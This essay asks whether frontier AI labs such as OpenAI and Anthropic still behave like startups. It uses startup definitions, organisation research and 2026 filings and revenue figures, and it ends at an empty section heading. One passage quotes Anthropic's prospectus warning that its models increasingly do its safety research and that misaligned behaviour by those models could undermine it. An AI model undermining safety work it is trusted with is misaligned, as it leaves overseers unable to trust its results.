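# Do frontier AI labs still behave like startups?

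## What makes a company a startup

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. The best-known independent labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups do similar work inside older companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising. A unit of Google gets Google's lawyers, accountants, sales force and planning calendar. OpenAI and Anthropic had to build their own while also changing their products.

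OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer small. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue in summer 2026 at over $40 billion and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion. Companies with that much revenue usually have a settled business. A carmaker of that size, for example, can tell its investors roughly what it will sell next year, to whom and at what price. It is much less clear that the labs can. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, a guide for investors ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, described the business models for AI as "untested and changing rapidly—practically by the week". Many observers continue to call the labs startups because a company may take in billions of dollars and still not know its future product.

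People who write about startups for a living define "startup" in at least three ways, and whether the word fits frontier AI labs depends on the definition.

### Three definitions

Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who has taught the subject at Stanford, starts from the business model, meaning how a company makes money. As Blank (2010), in *What’s A Startup?*, tells it, a founder begins with a vision of a product and a set of guesses: who the customers are, how the product will reach them, what to charge, which partners to find. The startup exists to test those guesses, and most founders have to change the model at least once. By *Search versus Execute* (2012) his wording had become "a temporary organization designed to search for a repeatable and scalable business model". Once the founders know the model, they stop searching and start executing. (Organisation researchers draw a similar line between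 exploration and exploitation.)

Blank wrote in 2010 that a founder knows the search is over when revenue or users start to rise in a repeatable way that the founder predicted. The prediction matters because growth that surprises the founders shows that customers want something, but it is weaker evidence that the company understands its own business.

Blank is serious about the word "temporary." "There's a two-year-old startup and a 10-year-old failure," he told an interviewer in Xconomy's *Startup Guru Steve Blank Says It's Time for E-Schools, Not B-Schools* (2011). OpenAI seems too old to qualify if its age is counted from its founding in 2015, but it spent its first years mostly on research and had little to sell. It is four years old if counted from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Blank also allows a startup to be a new division of an existing company, so having Google as a parent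 does not disqualify DeepMind.

Eric Ries, who developed the "lean startup" method, emphasises uncertainty. *What is a startup?* (2010), on his blog Startup Lessons Learned, describes a "human institution" that sets out to deliver a new product or service "under conditions of extreme uncertainty". Ries uses "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can estimate the likely outcome, and distinguishes it from high risk. An investor who buys many risky shares can model the likely return quite well, and a bank can judge a loan to a business that copies an existing one in every detail, because its success depends only on decent execution. The definition covers companies of any size, and Ries writes that large companies in a startup situation often fail because they cannot reorient in time. In a talk that Stanford's entrepreneurship programme published as STVP's *The Lean Startup Debunking Myths of Entrepreneurship*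 (2024), he recalled that a US Army audience at the Pentagon grasped the idea faster than many technology founders had.

Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches very young companies, defines a startup as "a company designed to grow fast" in *Startup = Growth* (2012). This is his only criterion, and he says everything else that people associate with startups follows from it. A new barbershop is not a startup because it has to cut each customer's hair in person, whereas a search engine can serve everybody. For companies in the Y Combinator programme, he considers growth of 5–7% a week good and 10% exceptional, preferably measured in revenue, and takes 1% as a sign that the founders haven't yet worked out what they are doing. Because growth compounds, a company growing 1% a week is 1.7 times as large after a year, while one growing 5% is 12.6 times as large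 and one growing 10% is 142 times as large.

Graham treats being a startup as a matter of degree, calling it "a pole, not a threshold". He says a successful startup typically grows slowly while its founders look for something people want, then grows rapidly, then slows as it reaches its own limits and those of its markets.

Most young technology firms satisfy all three definitions, but a firm can satisfy some and not others. Tern, an invented example, is twelve years old and sells translation software to law offices. It has charged the same kind of customer a monthly fee through the same website for years, and its revenue triples annually. But its engineers rebuild the software every few months, and nobody at Tern can say what it will do next spring. The software first translated contracts, then drafted them, and has recently begun to negotiate them with the other side's software.

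Graham would call Tern a startup because it is built to grow fast and does. Ries probably would too, because Tern keeps delivering something new that nobody can model in advance. Blank would disagree, because Tern is far too old and found its customers, price and sales channel long ago. If the engineers froze the software, Ries would no longer call Tern a startup, and only Graham still would. If Tern were instead two years old, with flat revenue and its third pricing scheme, Blank would call it a textbook startup, but Graham would say it was at most in the slow first phase of one.

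Blank's verdict on the original Tern is debatable, though. He lists product features, along with customers, channels and pricing, among the things a company has to settle in its business model, and Tern's features are far from settled. Similarly, the labs have price lists and sales channels but keep changing what the customer gets.

Fast growth alone is a poor guide to whether a large lab is still a startup, because a firm can grow quickly on a business it already understands well. A better definition combines Blank's emphasis on search with Ries's emphasis on uncertainty about the product. Under this definition, a startup is a young organisation still searching for a product and a business model that work and can grow. Revenue is not part of the definition, because a company can have a lot of it and still be searching.

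### What an established firm has instead

Blank contrasts the startup with the company, a permanent organisation that executes a business model it has already found. A company's managers know which products customers want and how best to deliver them, which Blank (2015) calls "a series of knowns" in *Fear of Failure and Lack of Speed In a Large Corporation*. A startup has little time and money, so its founders give up that certainty for speed and accept decisions that are good enough.

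Once a company knows its business model, Blank writes in *Why Companies are Not Startups* (2014), it adds an organisation chart that fixes who answers to whom, staged procedures for developing products, performance indicators for every department, and bonuses for meeting the quarterly or yearly plan. Most employees take the model as given and concentrate on carrying it out. Blank thinks a startup still searching for its model should not have sales and marketing departments yet, because founders who set them up are assuming a business model they should still be testing.

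Established firms usually have two other features that Blank says less about. The first is a strategy that outlasts a budget cycle, so a project that makes sense one January still has staff and money the next. The second is people whose job is to check others' work without depending on them. The standard example is internal audit, which checks the company's own controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks.

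Blank sees procedure mainly as a drawback. He writes that each new process for execution reduces innovation a little more. That may be mostly true for a company that sells photo-sharing apps, but an AI lab's procedures include the tests used to decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale. A target for return on assets and a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons both slow the engineers down, but only the test protects people outside the company. A lab that prides itself on staying nimble can end up with neither.

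### Startups, corporations or something new

Observers who know all this still disagree about whether the labs are startups. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, called OpenAI a startup in his introduction to *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* because outsiders had no real data about its business. That reason depends on secrecy, so it stopped applying to Anthropic in October 2026, when the company published the prospectus that US law requires before a first public sale of shares. Morningstar's observation about business models that keep changing is a better reason, since it holds even when a company discloses its finances.

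Others see ordinary large corporations with a flattering name. In *Stop calling them labs*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, Sawyer argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are "tech companies, pure and simple". He points out that laboratories do not sell software to hundreds of millions of users or hire large numbers of lobbyists, and argues that the word makes profit-seeking firms sound like harmless researchers. He would keep it for research groups inside the companies and for organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. Several readers replied that "AI company" is too broad, since anyone who puts a thin product on top of ChatGPT now claims to be one, while "lab" identifies the few firms that train the large models. Sawyer answered that any agreed term could identify them, even "AI bananas". One reader then pointed out that "lab" does describe these firms,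 because scientific experiments are a large part of their work. The term "frontier lab" survives mostly because people understand it, but it should not suggest a university department.

The labs can also be seen as ordinary companies on financial grounds. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are following the technology industry's standard playbook, and their growing losses are not evidence of anything unusual, since Amazon lost money for its first nine years. Anthropic may already be past the loss-making stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing a profitable company, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also points towards maturity, because the cover leaves unchecked the box for an "emerging growth company", a legal category with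 lighter disclosure duties for newcomers with smaller revenues.

A third group finds no good precedent. You and Bye judge that the two labs are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. When Anthropic began the listing process, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that no company had ever gone public on a US exchange at a value above $1 trillion, and that three might do so that year. The warnings to investors are equally unusual. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Mowshowitz notices a tension in the filing between Anthropic's wish to claim a great mission and its wish to sound as much as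 possible like a normal company.

### Five questions

These descriptions conflict partly because each is based on a different aspect of the company. People who look at revenue growth and people who look at the personnel department can disagree and both be right. Five smaller questions are easier to answer with evidence, though the answers may not agree.

Growth is the easiest trait to measure. For companies as large as the frontier labs, revenue that more than doubles every year counts as startup behaviour, since You and Bye call it extremely rare for a technology company above $1 billion. Growth of 20–30% a year, their figure for mature technology giants, would count against it. Graham's weekly benchmark does not apply here because he set it for tiny firms. Even a company that triples its revenue in a year grows by only about 2.1% a week.

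Most of the published figures are for run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Peers, in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, describes it as roughly the last month's revenue times twelve, and complains that it is not quite what investors need to know. When a firm grows fast, its run-rate revenue is much higher than its booked revenue. A company that takes in $1 million in January and grows by 10% a month books about $21 million over the year, but its December run rate is about $34 million.

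The two labs also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share when its models are sold this way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who puts the effect at 6–10% of Anthropic's revenue, far too little to explain the $25 billion revenue gap between the companies.

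Product certainty is how confidently a firm can predict, a year or more ahead, what it will sell, to whom and how. New versions of a familiar product are weak evidence that a firm is a startup, because every manufacturer is unsure about the details of next year's model. Better signs are revenue from a kind of product that hardly existed a year earlier, unplanned launches, and withdrawals soon after launch. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, most of it before ChatGPT existed; a year later its run rate was $1 billion. Product lines that last for years and published plans that come true would be evidence that a firm is not a startup.

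A company's strategy can stay the same while its products change, so it needs separate treatment. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. A company could follow that plan for a decade without knowing what it will sell. In its strategy, a company behaves like a startup if it drops or reverses priorities within a single budget year. In late 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and, as Fortune reported, put off work on advertising and online shopping for eight weeks. An established firm might respond to a rival in the same way, so one such episode is weak evidence of startup behaviour. A lab would look much more like a startup if it rarely returned to the plans it had put off.

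Structure covers who does what and how much of it the company has written down. In a startup, founders typically work across every department and roles shift with the latest project, while an established firm typically has specialised managers, stable reporting lines and formal decision rights. OpenAI has some of each. In July 2026, when it had roughly 4,500 employees, its co-founder Greg Brockman was spending most of his time writing code, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI*, published by The Information. Five months earlier, OpenAI had hired a chief people officer who had held senior posts at Roblox, Google, Palantir and Meta (OpenAI, *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer*, 2026).

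Controls are the hardest to judge from outside. The main written control is the safety framework, a lab's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if a model has them. A lab behaves like a startup if the people who want to release a model also decide whether it is safe, or if managers loosen a rule once it becomes a burden. It behaves like an established firm if a team that does not report to those managers can delay a launch and has done so. A lab may revise a rule because of what its testers have learned, without weakening it, so the reason for a change and its timing both matter.

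A lab's legal form is only a limited safeguard. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how to balance the two, and this duty does not by itself make anyone responsible for checking a model before release. People also no longer do all of the checking. In the prospectus passages Nolan quotes, Anthropic discloses that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine the work.

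## What organisation research predicts when the product keeps changing

A company can write a useful job description only if it knows what the job is. Tern, the invented translation firm, might first have hired a tester to compare each translated contract with the original. Once the software drafted contracts from scratch, there was no original to compare them with, and once it negotiated them, the tester had to judge whether it had conceded too much. A manager could rewrite the job description after each change, but by the third rewrite most would just tell the tester to work out what needs checking.

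Rules and fixed roles are based on how a company handled past problems. A new product brings problems that no rule covers, so employees take them to a manager, who takes the harder ones further up. This works a few times a year, but if it happens every day, the people at the top can't keep up, and employees begin to settle problems with whichever colleague knows most about them, regardless of who reports to whom. The official roles then match less and less of the work, and nobody has much reason to update them. Once the product settles, the same problems recur, and writing down the answers takes less effort than working them out again.

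### Why an unsettled product keeps roles loose

The classic version of this argument is Burns and Stalker's *The Management of Innovation* (1961), based on a study of about twenty British firms, many of which were trying to move into electronics. A "mechanistic" firm, in their terms, defines each person's function, methods, responsibilities and powers. In an "organic" firm, functions are fluid, and people deal with colleagues in other departments as much as with their superiors and subordinates. Burns and Stalker considered the organic form more appropriate for industries undergoing change. They did not think it better in general, and a firm whose product stays the same has little use for it.

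The organic form demands more of the people who work in it. Burns and Stalker point out that when a mechanistic firm tells a manager what to attend to, "he is also told what he does not have to bother with". An organic firm removes that protection, so any problem may become anyone's responsibility, and the job requires a much larger commitment. This also makes work harder for people who check others, such as safety testers, because they need to be able to treat the launch date as somebody else's problem.

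A changing product or market puts pressure on a firm to adopt a looser structure, but firms don't always respond. Burns and Stalker found that managers often resisted because they had departments and status to protect.

*Patterns of Industrial Innovation*, a 1978 article by William Abernathy and James Utterback, describes how firms change as their industry matures. In a new industry, they argued, firms compete by changing the product, because neither makers nor customers know yet what it should be. Eventually one version wins, which they call the dominant design. The Ford Model T is a standard example. Customers then expect its main features, so rivals gain little by offering something very different and start competing on cost. Innovation moves from the product to the process of making it. Firms buy specialised equipment and divide the work into narrower jobs, which makes later changes to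 the product expensive. Management also shifts from an informal, entrepreneurial style to an emphasis on goals and rules.

It is hard to place AI labs on this timetable. Nearly all of them use the same neural network design, the transformer, and spend enormous sums on data centres, which looks like the late stage. But the same chips can run a chatbot one year and a software-writing agent the next, so a data centre does not tie its owner to one product as a car plant does. An AI lab's product could therefore remain unsettled for quite a long time after its technology has settled, which a model based mostly on the history of manufacturing does not really cover.

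In Abernathy and Utterback's model, firms turn to efficiency because their market has settled. March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) explains why a firm might do so too early. Exploration and exploitation compete for the same money and staff, and exploitation's returns are more certain and arrive sooner. A team improving an existing product can show results within weeks, while a team looking for a new one may work for three years and find nothing. Managers who compare the two will usually fund the improvement. The company then gets better at what it already does, which makes the next new idea look even less attractive. March thought this could work well for a while but eventually ruin the company.

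He illustrated the problem with a simulation. In it, reality is a list of statements, each true or false. Employees have beliefs about them, many of them wrong, and the company has an official set of beliefs. Employees gradually adopt the official beliefs, while the company learns from employees who are right more often than it is. If employees adopt the official beliefs quickly, everybody soon agrees and learning stops before all the mistakes are corrected. If they adopt them slowly, unusual beliefs survive long enough for the company to learn from them. March then let reality change over time. The beliefs of a company with a fixed workforce gradually became less accurate, and a moderate flow of new recruits prevented this. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their beliefs were more varied.

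These theories make conflicting predictions for a lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Managers have strong reason to refine what they already sell to a large base of paying customers, but because that product may be obsolete in a year, they also have reason to keep searching for new ones, and so to keep the structure loose.

### Young firms in Silicon Valley

The best-documented evidence on young technology firms comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, led by James Baron and Michael Hannan. It covered Silicon Valley firms with at least ten employees, most of them no more than ten years old, in fields such as computing, semiconductors and biotechnology. The researchers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model he or she had started with, and the chief executive about the model at the time of the interview.

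*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) sorted the answers by what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them and how it would control their work. These criteria allow 36 combinations, but the answers clustered around five.

| Employment model | What keeps staff | Basis for hiring | Control of work | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 34% |
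| Commitment | Belonging ("love") | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 13% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | The boss | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the role | Formal procedures | 6% |

About 30% of the founders had a plan that fit none of the five models. The star model resembles academic science, and 42% of the medical technology and research firms began with it, compared with less than 2% of the others. It is probably the closest of the five to how AI labs hire researchers.

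For 101 firms, the researchers had usable figures on staff turnover, covering 327 firm-years between 1991 and 1995. On average 13% of employees left each year. More people left when the chief executive's model differed from the founder's. The simplest regression in the paper implies annual turnover of about 7% in a firm that had kept its founder's model, and about 21% in one that had changed it on all three dimensions. (The paper's own text puts the gap at only 3.92 points, but it gets that figure by squaring a difference between two square roots, which is too low.)

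Most of those who left seem to have been long-serving employees. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with five or more years at the firm was 4.6 percentage points lower and the share who had joined in the past six months was 5.1 points higher, even after adjusting for overall turnover.

In the 54 firms with complete data, higher turnover also went with slower revenue growth. By the paper's estimates, a firm otherwise heading for sales of about $16 million would reach only about $13 million if its turnover a couple of years earlier had been ten points higher. A flow of newcomers helps in March's simulation, but March looked at how well a company understands a changing world in the long run, while Baron and colleagues looked at sales two years later. The findings could both be true, since a firm may need new people and still grow more slowly while it replaces the old ones.

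Baron and colleagues could not tell when firms changed models, so some may have changed because people were already leaving. They doubt this, partly because nobody in the interviews mentioned changing the culture to reduce turnover.

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, avoided much of this problem by counting only what happened after the firms joined the study. By June 2001, 28 of 154 firms had failed, meaning they had disbanded, disappeared without trace or been sold in what commentators at the time described as a failure. About half the firms in the study had changed their founder's model in some way. A change roughly tripled the risk of failure, while hiring an outsider as chief executive made no clear difference by itself. With so few failures the estimate is rough, and the reported statistics would fit a true effect anywhere between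 about 1.2 and 9 times, so the evidence that change raised the risk is stronger than the evidence for how much.

Changing the employment model had no clear effect on a firm's chances of going public. But among the 42 firms that went public after joining the study, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly if the model had changed under existing management. Compounded over three years, that difference would make a firm that kept its model worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that changed it. The difference was smaller, about 3% a month, when an outside chief executive had also come in. Hannan and colleagues suspect that employees react worse to a change when it comes from the leaders who made the original promises.

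Hannan and colleagues measured changes in the terms on which people work for a firm, so their results are not a warning against changing the product. They write that firms regularly change their products, leaders and production methods without losing their identity. A lab could replace everything it sells without changing the terms of work. It would change them if researchers who had joined to work on open-ended problems, among colleagues who judged them by scientific standards, had to work to a sales deadline.

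### The case for more structure

*Revisiting Burns and Stalker* (Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch, 2006) found that new internet ventures between 1996 and 2001 did better if their founding teams had more formal and more specialised roles, and if they had higher administrative intensity (roughly, more managers and administrators for their size). This contradicts the prediction that a loose structure suits turbulent markets, which should have applied to these start-ups more than to almost any other firms.

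Sine and his co-authors explain this with the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 argument that newness is itself a handicap. In a new firm, the staff are strangers to one another, they have to learn roles that nobody has performed before, and the firm has no stable ties to customers. An established firm in a turbulent market may have too many habits, but a new firm has hardly any. If its founders are duplicating some tasks and neglecting others, it will not gain much from further flexibility.

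This contradicts Burns and Stalker only if more structure has the same effect on every firm. They studied existing companies that entered a market their fixed roles did not suit, while Sine and colleagues studied ventures that started with very few roles. If the best amount of structure lies somewhere in between, adding more would help the new ventures and hurt the old companies. This doesn't seem to me to be a law, but it fits both sets of findings.

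The disagreement may also be partly about words. In *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, Kessler, Nixon and Nord reviewed the research that followed Burns and Stalker and found that researchers had measured organic and mechanistic structures inconsistently. A founding team can write down who decides on prices and still let everyone talk to each other. It then has both the formal roles that Sine and colleagues recommend and the sideways contact that Burns and Stalker associated with an organic firm.

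Baron and colleagues' data partly support introducing structure early. Among firms that kept their original model, bureaucracies did not have significantly higher turnover than any other model, even though switching to bureaucracy later usually drove people out. One founder in this group wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive and set up systems fit for a far larger company. Perhaps people don't mind procedures that were there when they joined, but feel cheated when a firm adds them later. Only a handful of firms began as bureaucracies, though, so the comparison is weak.

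The best structure also depends on what a firm is trying to achieve. *The myth of the flat start-up* (Lee, 2022) separates creative success from commercial success in a large sample of young video game companies. Flatter companies produced more novel ideas but were worse at turning them into profitable products. According to Fast Company Middle East, the studios in the sample made more than 190,000 games, and each extra layer of management was associated with customer ratings about 1% lower. Lee still advises founders to add managers, and says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why startups need hierarchical structure* that they should plan for them "way earlier than they think". An AI lab needs both kinds of success because it has to find new abilities and then sell them reliably to banks and hospitals.

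Some researchers think the important thing is that structure and strategy match. In two studies described in *Is Structure Good or Bad for Startups?*, evaluators preferred ventures that combined experimentation with informal structure, or planning with formal structure. But the studies measured opinions about the ventures' prospects, and evaluators may simply like a coherent story. Randomised trials are better evidence. One such trial, described in *The Family that Builds the Iron Cage Together Stays Together* (2024), covers 1,401 new ventures in Peru and supports the view that formal structure can hurt family firms by interfering with the loyalty that makes them work. A lab that relies on a shared sense of mission might have a similar problem, although AI labs are very different from family businesses in Peru.

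### From forty employees to several thousand

Most of these firms were much smaller than the AI labs. In Baron and colleagues' turnover data, the median firm had about 40 employees and the largest about 1,660. OpenAI has roughly 4,500, nearly three times as many as the largest firm. Applying either result to a company of that size goes well beyond the evidence.

The benefits that Sine and colleagues found should fade as a firm matures, because they come from overcoming the problems of being new, and a large lab already has customers, routines and a payroll department. But a firm that hires quickly stays new for longer than its age suggests. Suppose a company begins the year with 1,000 employees, loses 13% of them and ends the year with 2,000. Only 870 were there at the start, so more than half are still learning who does what. A month-old team working on a newly announced product is in much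 the same position as a start-up, even if the company is eleven years old.

A loose structure also becomes harder to maintain as a company grows. Forty people form 780 possible pairs, and everybody can know roughly what everybody else is doing. Among 4,500 people there are about 10 million pairs. Nobody can run a company that size through sideways conversations alone, so the classic theory probably applies only to parts of it. The teams nearest the product may stay organic while the people who handle pay, contracts and tax work much as they would at a carmaker. An outsider who visits only one of these departments will get the wrong idea of the company.

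It is less clear how a firm's size affects the harm from changing its employment model. Hannan and colleagues think founders shape a firm's identity most strongly when it is small, because they work beside their employees and have recruited many of them personally. That suggests a change would do less harm in a large lab. But they also suggest that identities harden with age, and they note that employees in 1990s Silicon Valley who disliked a change could easily find work elsewhere. Leading AI researchers can do that too, so the finding of harm may apply to large labs more than the difference in size suggests.

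### What to expect of an AI lab

Organisation theory predicts that when a lab cannot foresee its products, it will set priorities for a few months at a time and then review them. Managers have little reason to fix next year's headcount for a product that may not exist by the autumn. Computing capacity is an exception because data centres take years to build, so a lab has to order it long before knowing what it will run. The theory would therefore fit a lab that signed a ten-year electricity contract while planning its products ten weeks ahead, but not one that drew up a two-year list of products and delivered most of them.

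Frequent reorganisation follows from the same uncertainty. When employees shift to the latest problem, the organisation chart goes out of date, and managers have to redraw it to match what people already do. The Stanford results suggest that these changes need not do much damage if the terms of employment stay the same. If a reorganisation changes those terms, for example by moving researchers into product work, long-serving staff are the most likely to leave. The losses may be worse where the founders are still in charge, because they made the original promises.

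We should also expect teams' work to overlap. If nobody knows which approach will work, a sensible manager may let two groups try different ones, and March's simulation gives a reason to preserve such differences for a while. But two teams may also build the same thing because nobody has decided whose job it is. The two situations look alike from outside, and one way to tell them apart is to ask whether somebody chose to run both projects and has a date for picking between them.

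The prediction with the most serious consequences is that safety checks will lag behind products. No study described here measured safety checks at an AI lab, so this is an inference from the general argument. Like other rules, a check is based on knowledge of what goes wrong, which somebody has to acquire first. Suppose a safety team needs six months to learn how a new kind of product fails and build a test for it. The test is useful for 18 months if the product changes every two years, but if the product changes every six months, it is replaced just as the test is ready.

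March's argument suggests that managers will also tend to underfund this work. A new feature brings in revenue within weeks, while a good check prevents an accident that might have happened years later. Young technology firms have neglected more ordinary safeguards for similar reasons. Only 6.6% of the firms in the Stanford project had the kind of formal personnel management found at typical companies, according to the Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy*, and nearly half left such tasks to the employees themselves. Engineers disliked personnel departments for adding costs and slowing decisions, but those departments also gave employees somewhere to report misconduct.

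The lag should be shorter for checks that do not depend on the product. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon remains relevant if the lab switches from selling a chatbot to selling an agent that works unsupervised. But a test of what an agent might do with a customer's bank account has to wait until someone thinks of selling an agent that can use one.

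## Company filings: growth, size and who holds control

Until late 2026, anyone testing such predictions on an independent frontier lab had to rely mostly on announcements and leaks. Better evidence became available when Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and added results for July to September on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November. They sold for $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has delayed any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its figures still come from its executives and people who have seen its accounts.

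A prospectus must contain audited accounts for past full years. But almost every figure quoted about Anthropic covers part of 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the interim statements for that period are unaudited. These statements are still better evidence than a remark to a reporter, because investors can sue a company over a false figure in its prospectus.

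### How fast the labs are growing

Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). This fourteenfold increase is equivalent to compound growth of about 5.2% a week for a year. Graham considers 5–7% a week good for tiny firms, so this rate is remarkable for a company with billions in revenue.

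Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter but 47% in the third. Weekly growth fell from about 7.1% to 3.0%, which is below Graham's range. At the slower pace, a company would still more than quadruple its revenue in a year, while a mature technology giant might grow by 25%.

Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up again. Price cuts and discounts also had an effect, which Anthropic put at about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan. If Mowshowitz is right, a few disappointing models can change the growth rate of a $17 billion quarter, which would be unusual in a business with a settled product.

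According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second. It has been much less profitable than Anthropic. Стаценко (2026), in *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд*, puts its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about two dollars for each dollar it took in. Adjusted figures leave out certain costs, such as share-based pay, and the two labs may not leave out the same ones.

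| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Change on the previous quarter | Up 47% | Up nearly 50% |
| Change on a year earlier | About twelvefold | Almost threefold |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Employees | About 5,300 (September) | Roughly 4,500 (July) |
| Where the financial figures come from | Unaudited accounts in a public filing | Company statements and press reports, unaudited |

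Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but Nolan explains that most of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed the holders rose as investors valued the company more highly.

OpenAI's annualised revenue is higher than its quarterly revenue implies. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annualised figure at about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion would amount to only $40 billion over a year. The gap suggests that OpenAI earned about $4.2 billion in September alone, well above its monthly average of $3.3 billion for the quarter.

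OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter and by nearly 50% in the third, then stopped growing, at least for a while. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the annualised figure at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and that the company was running nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter.

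Missed projections matter here because Blank counts only predicted growth as a sign that the search is over. OpenAI fails that test. Anthropic also failed it, but by beating its targets. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, published some months before the slowdown, said the company "keeps beating its own growth metrics". This evidence is only moderately strong, since some managers set targets they expect to miss or beat. But if a carmaker's sales came in 20% below plan, the cause would probably be something unusual, such as a recession or a recall.

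### Staff, costs and customers

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes. Even if nobody left in between, more than four fifths of the staff had been there for less than two years. Anthropic is still largely a new firm in the sense that mattered to Sine and colleagues.

Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the twelve months to September, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) places it just below the chipmaker Nvidia, which had $7.2 million per employee. Nobody has published a comparable figure for OpenAI. Multiplying each lab's third-quarter revenue by four and dividing by its headcount gives a rough estimate of about $12.8 million for Anthropic and $8.9 million for OpenAI. Anthropic's figure is slightly inflated because its revenue includes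 the full price of sales through cloud providers.

The ratio is so high partly because machines do most of the work that customers pay for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute (computing power, mostly from AI chips in data centres) and related infrastructure, and $3.2 billion on personnel. Compute alone cost the equivalent of 55% of revenue. A typical software company spends most of its money on people, whom it can quickly move to another project if its plans change. In this respect a frontier lab is more like an airline, which has to pay for its aircraft whether or not they are full.

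Anthropic knows who its customers are. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had brought in more than $10 million. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend, as a group, about nine times as much as they did then.

Anthropic depends heavily on a few customers. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors. And 5–7% came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Some outside experts think many of these were rivals who asked Claude huge numbers of questions to train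 their own models on the answers.

OpenAI's mix of customers can shift within a single quarter. According to 杨, Friar said that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter while consumer revenue had risen by 20%, and that each now made up half of the total. From these figures, business customers provided only about three eighths of revenue in the second quarter but three quarters of the growth in the third. OpenAI could hardly have planned for this in its annual budget.

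### A legal category for young companies

Congress created the "emerging growth company" category in 2012 for firms with annual revenue below $1 billion, and regulators raised the limit to $1.235 billion in 2022 to adjust for inflation. A firm under the limit can go public with fewer years of audited accounts, disclose less about executives' pay and delay an outside check on its internal controls.

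The company-status boxes on Anthropic's filing are not much help in deciding whether it is still a startup. Anthropic could not tick the box for "emerging growth company" because its 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, nearly four times the limit. But that status depends on a company's size and how recently it listed, not on whether it has a settled product, so a chain of dental clinics with revenue of $500 million could qualify on its first day of trading. Anthropic did tick the box for "non-accelerated filer", a group made up mostly of much smaller companies, because a company cannot join the larger categories until it has reported to the public for a year.

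### Who controls Anthropic

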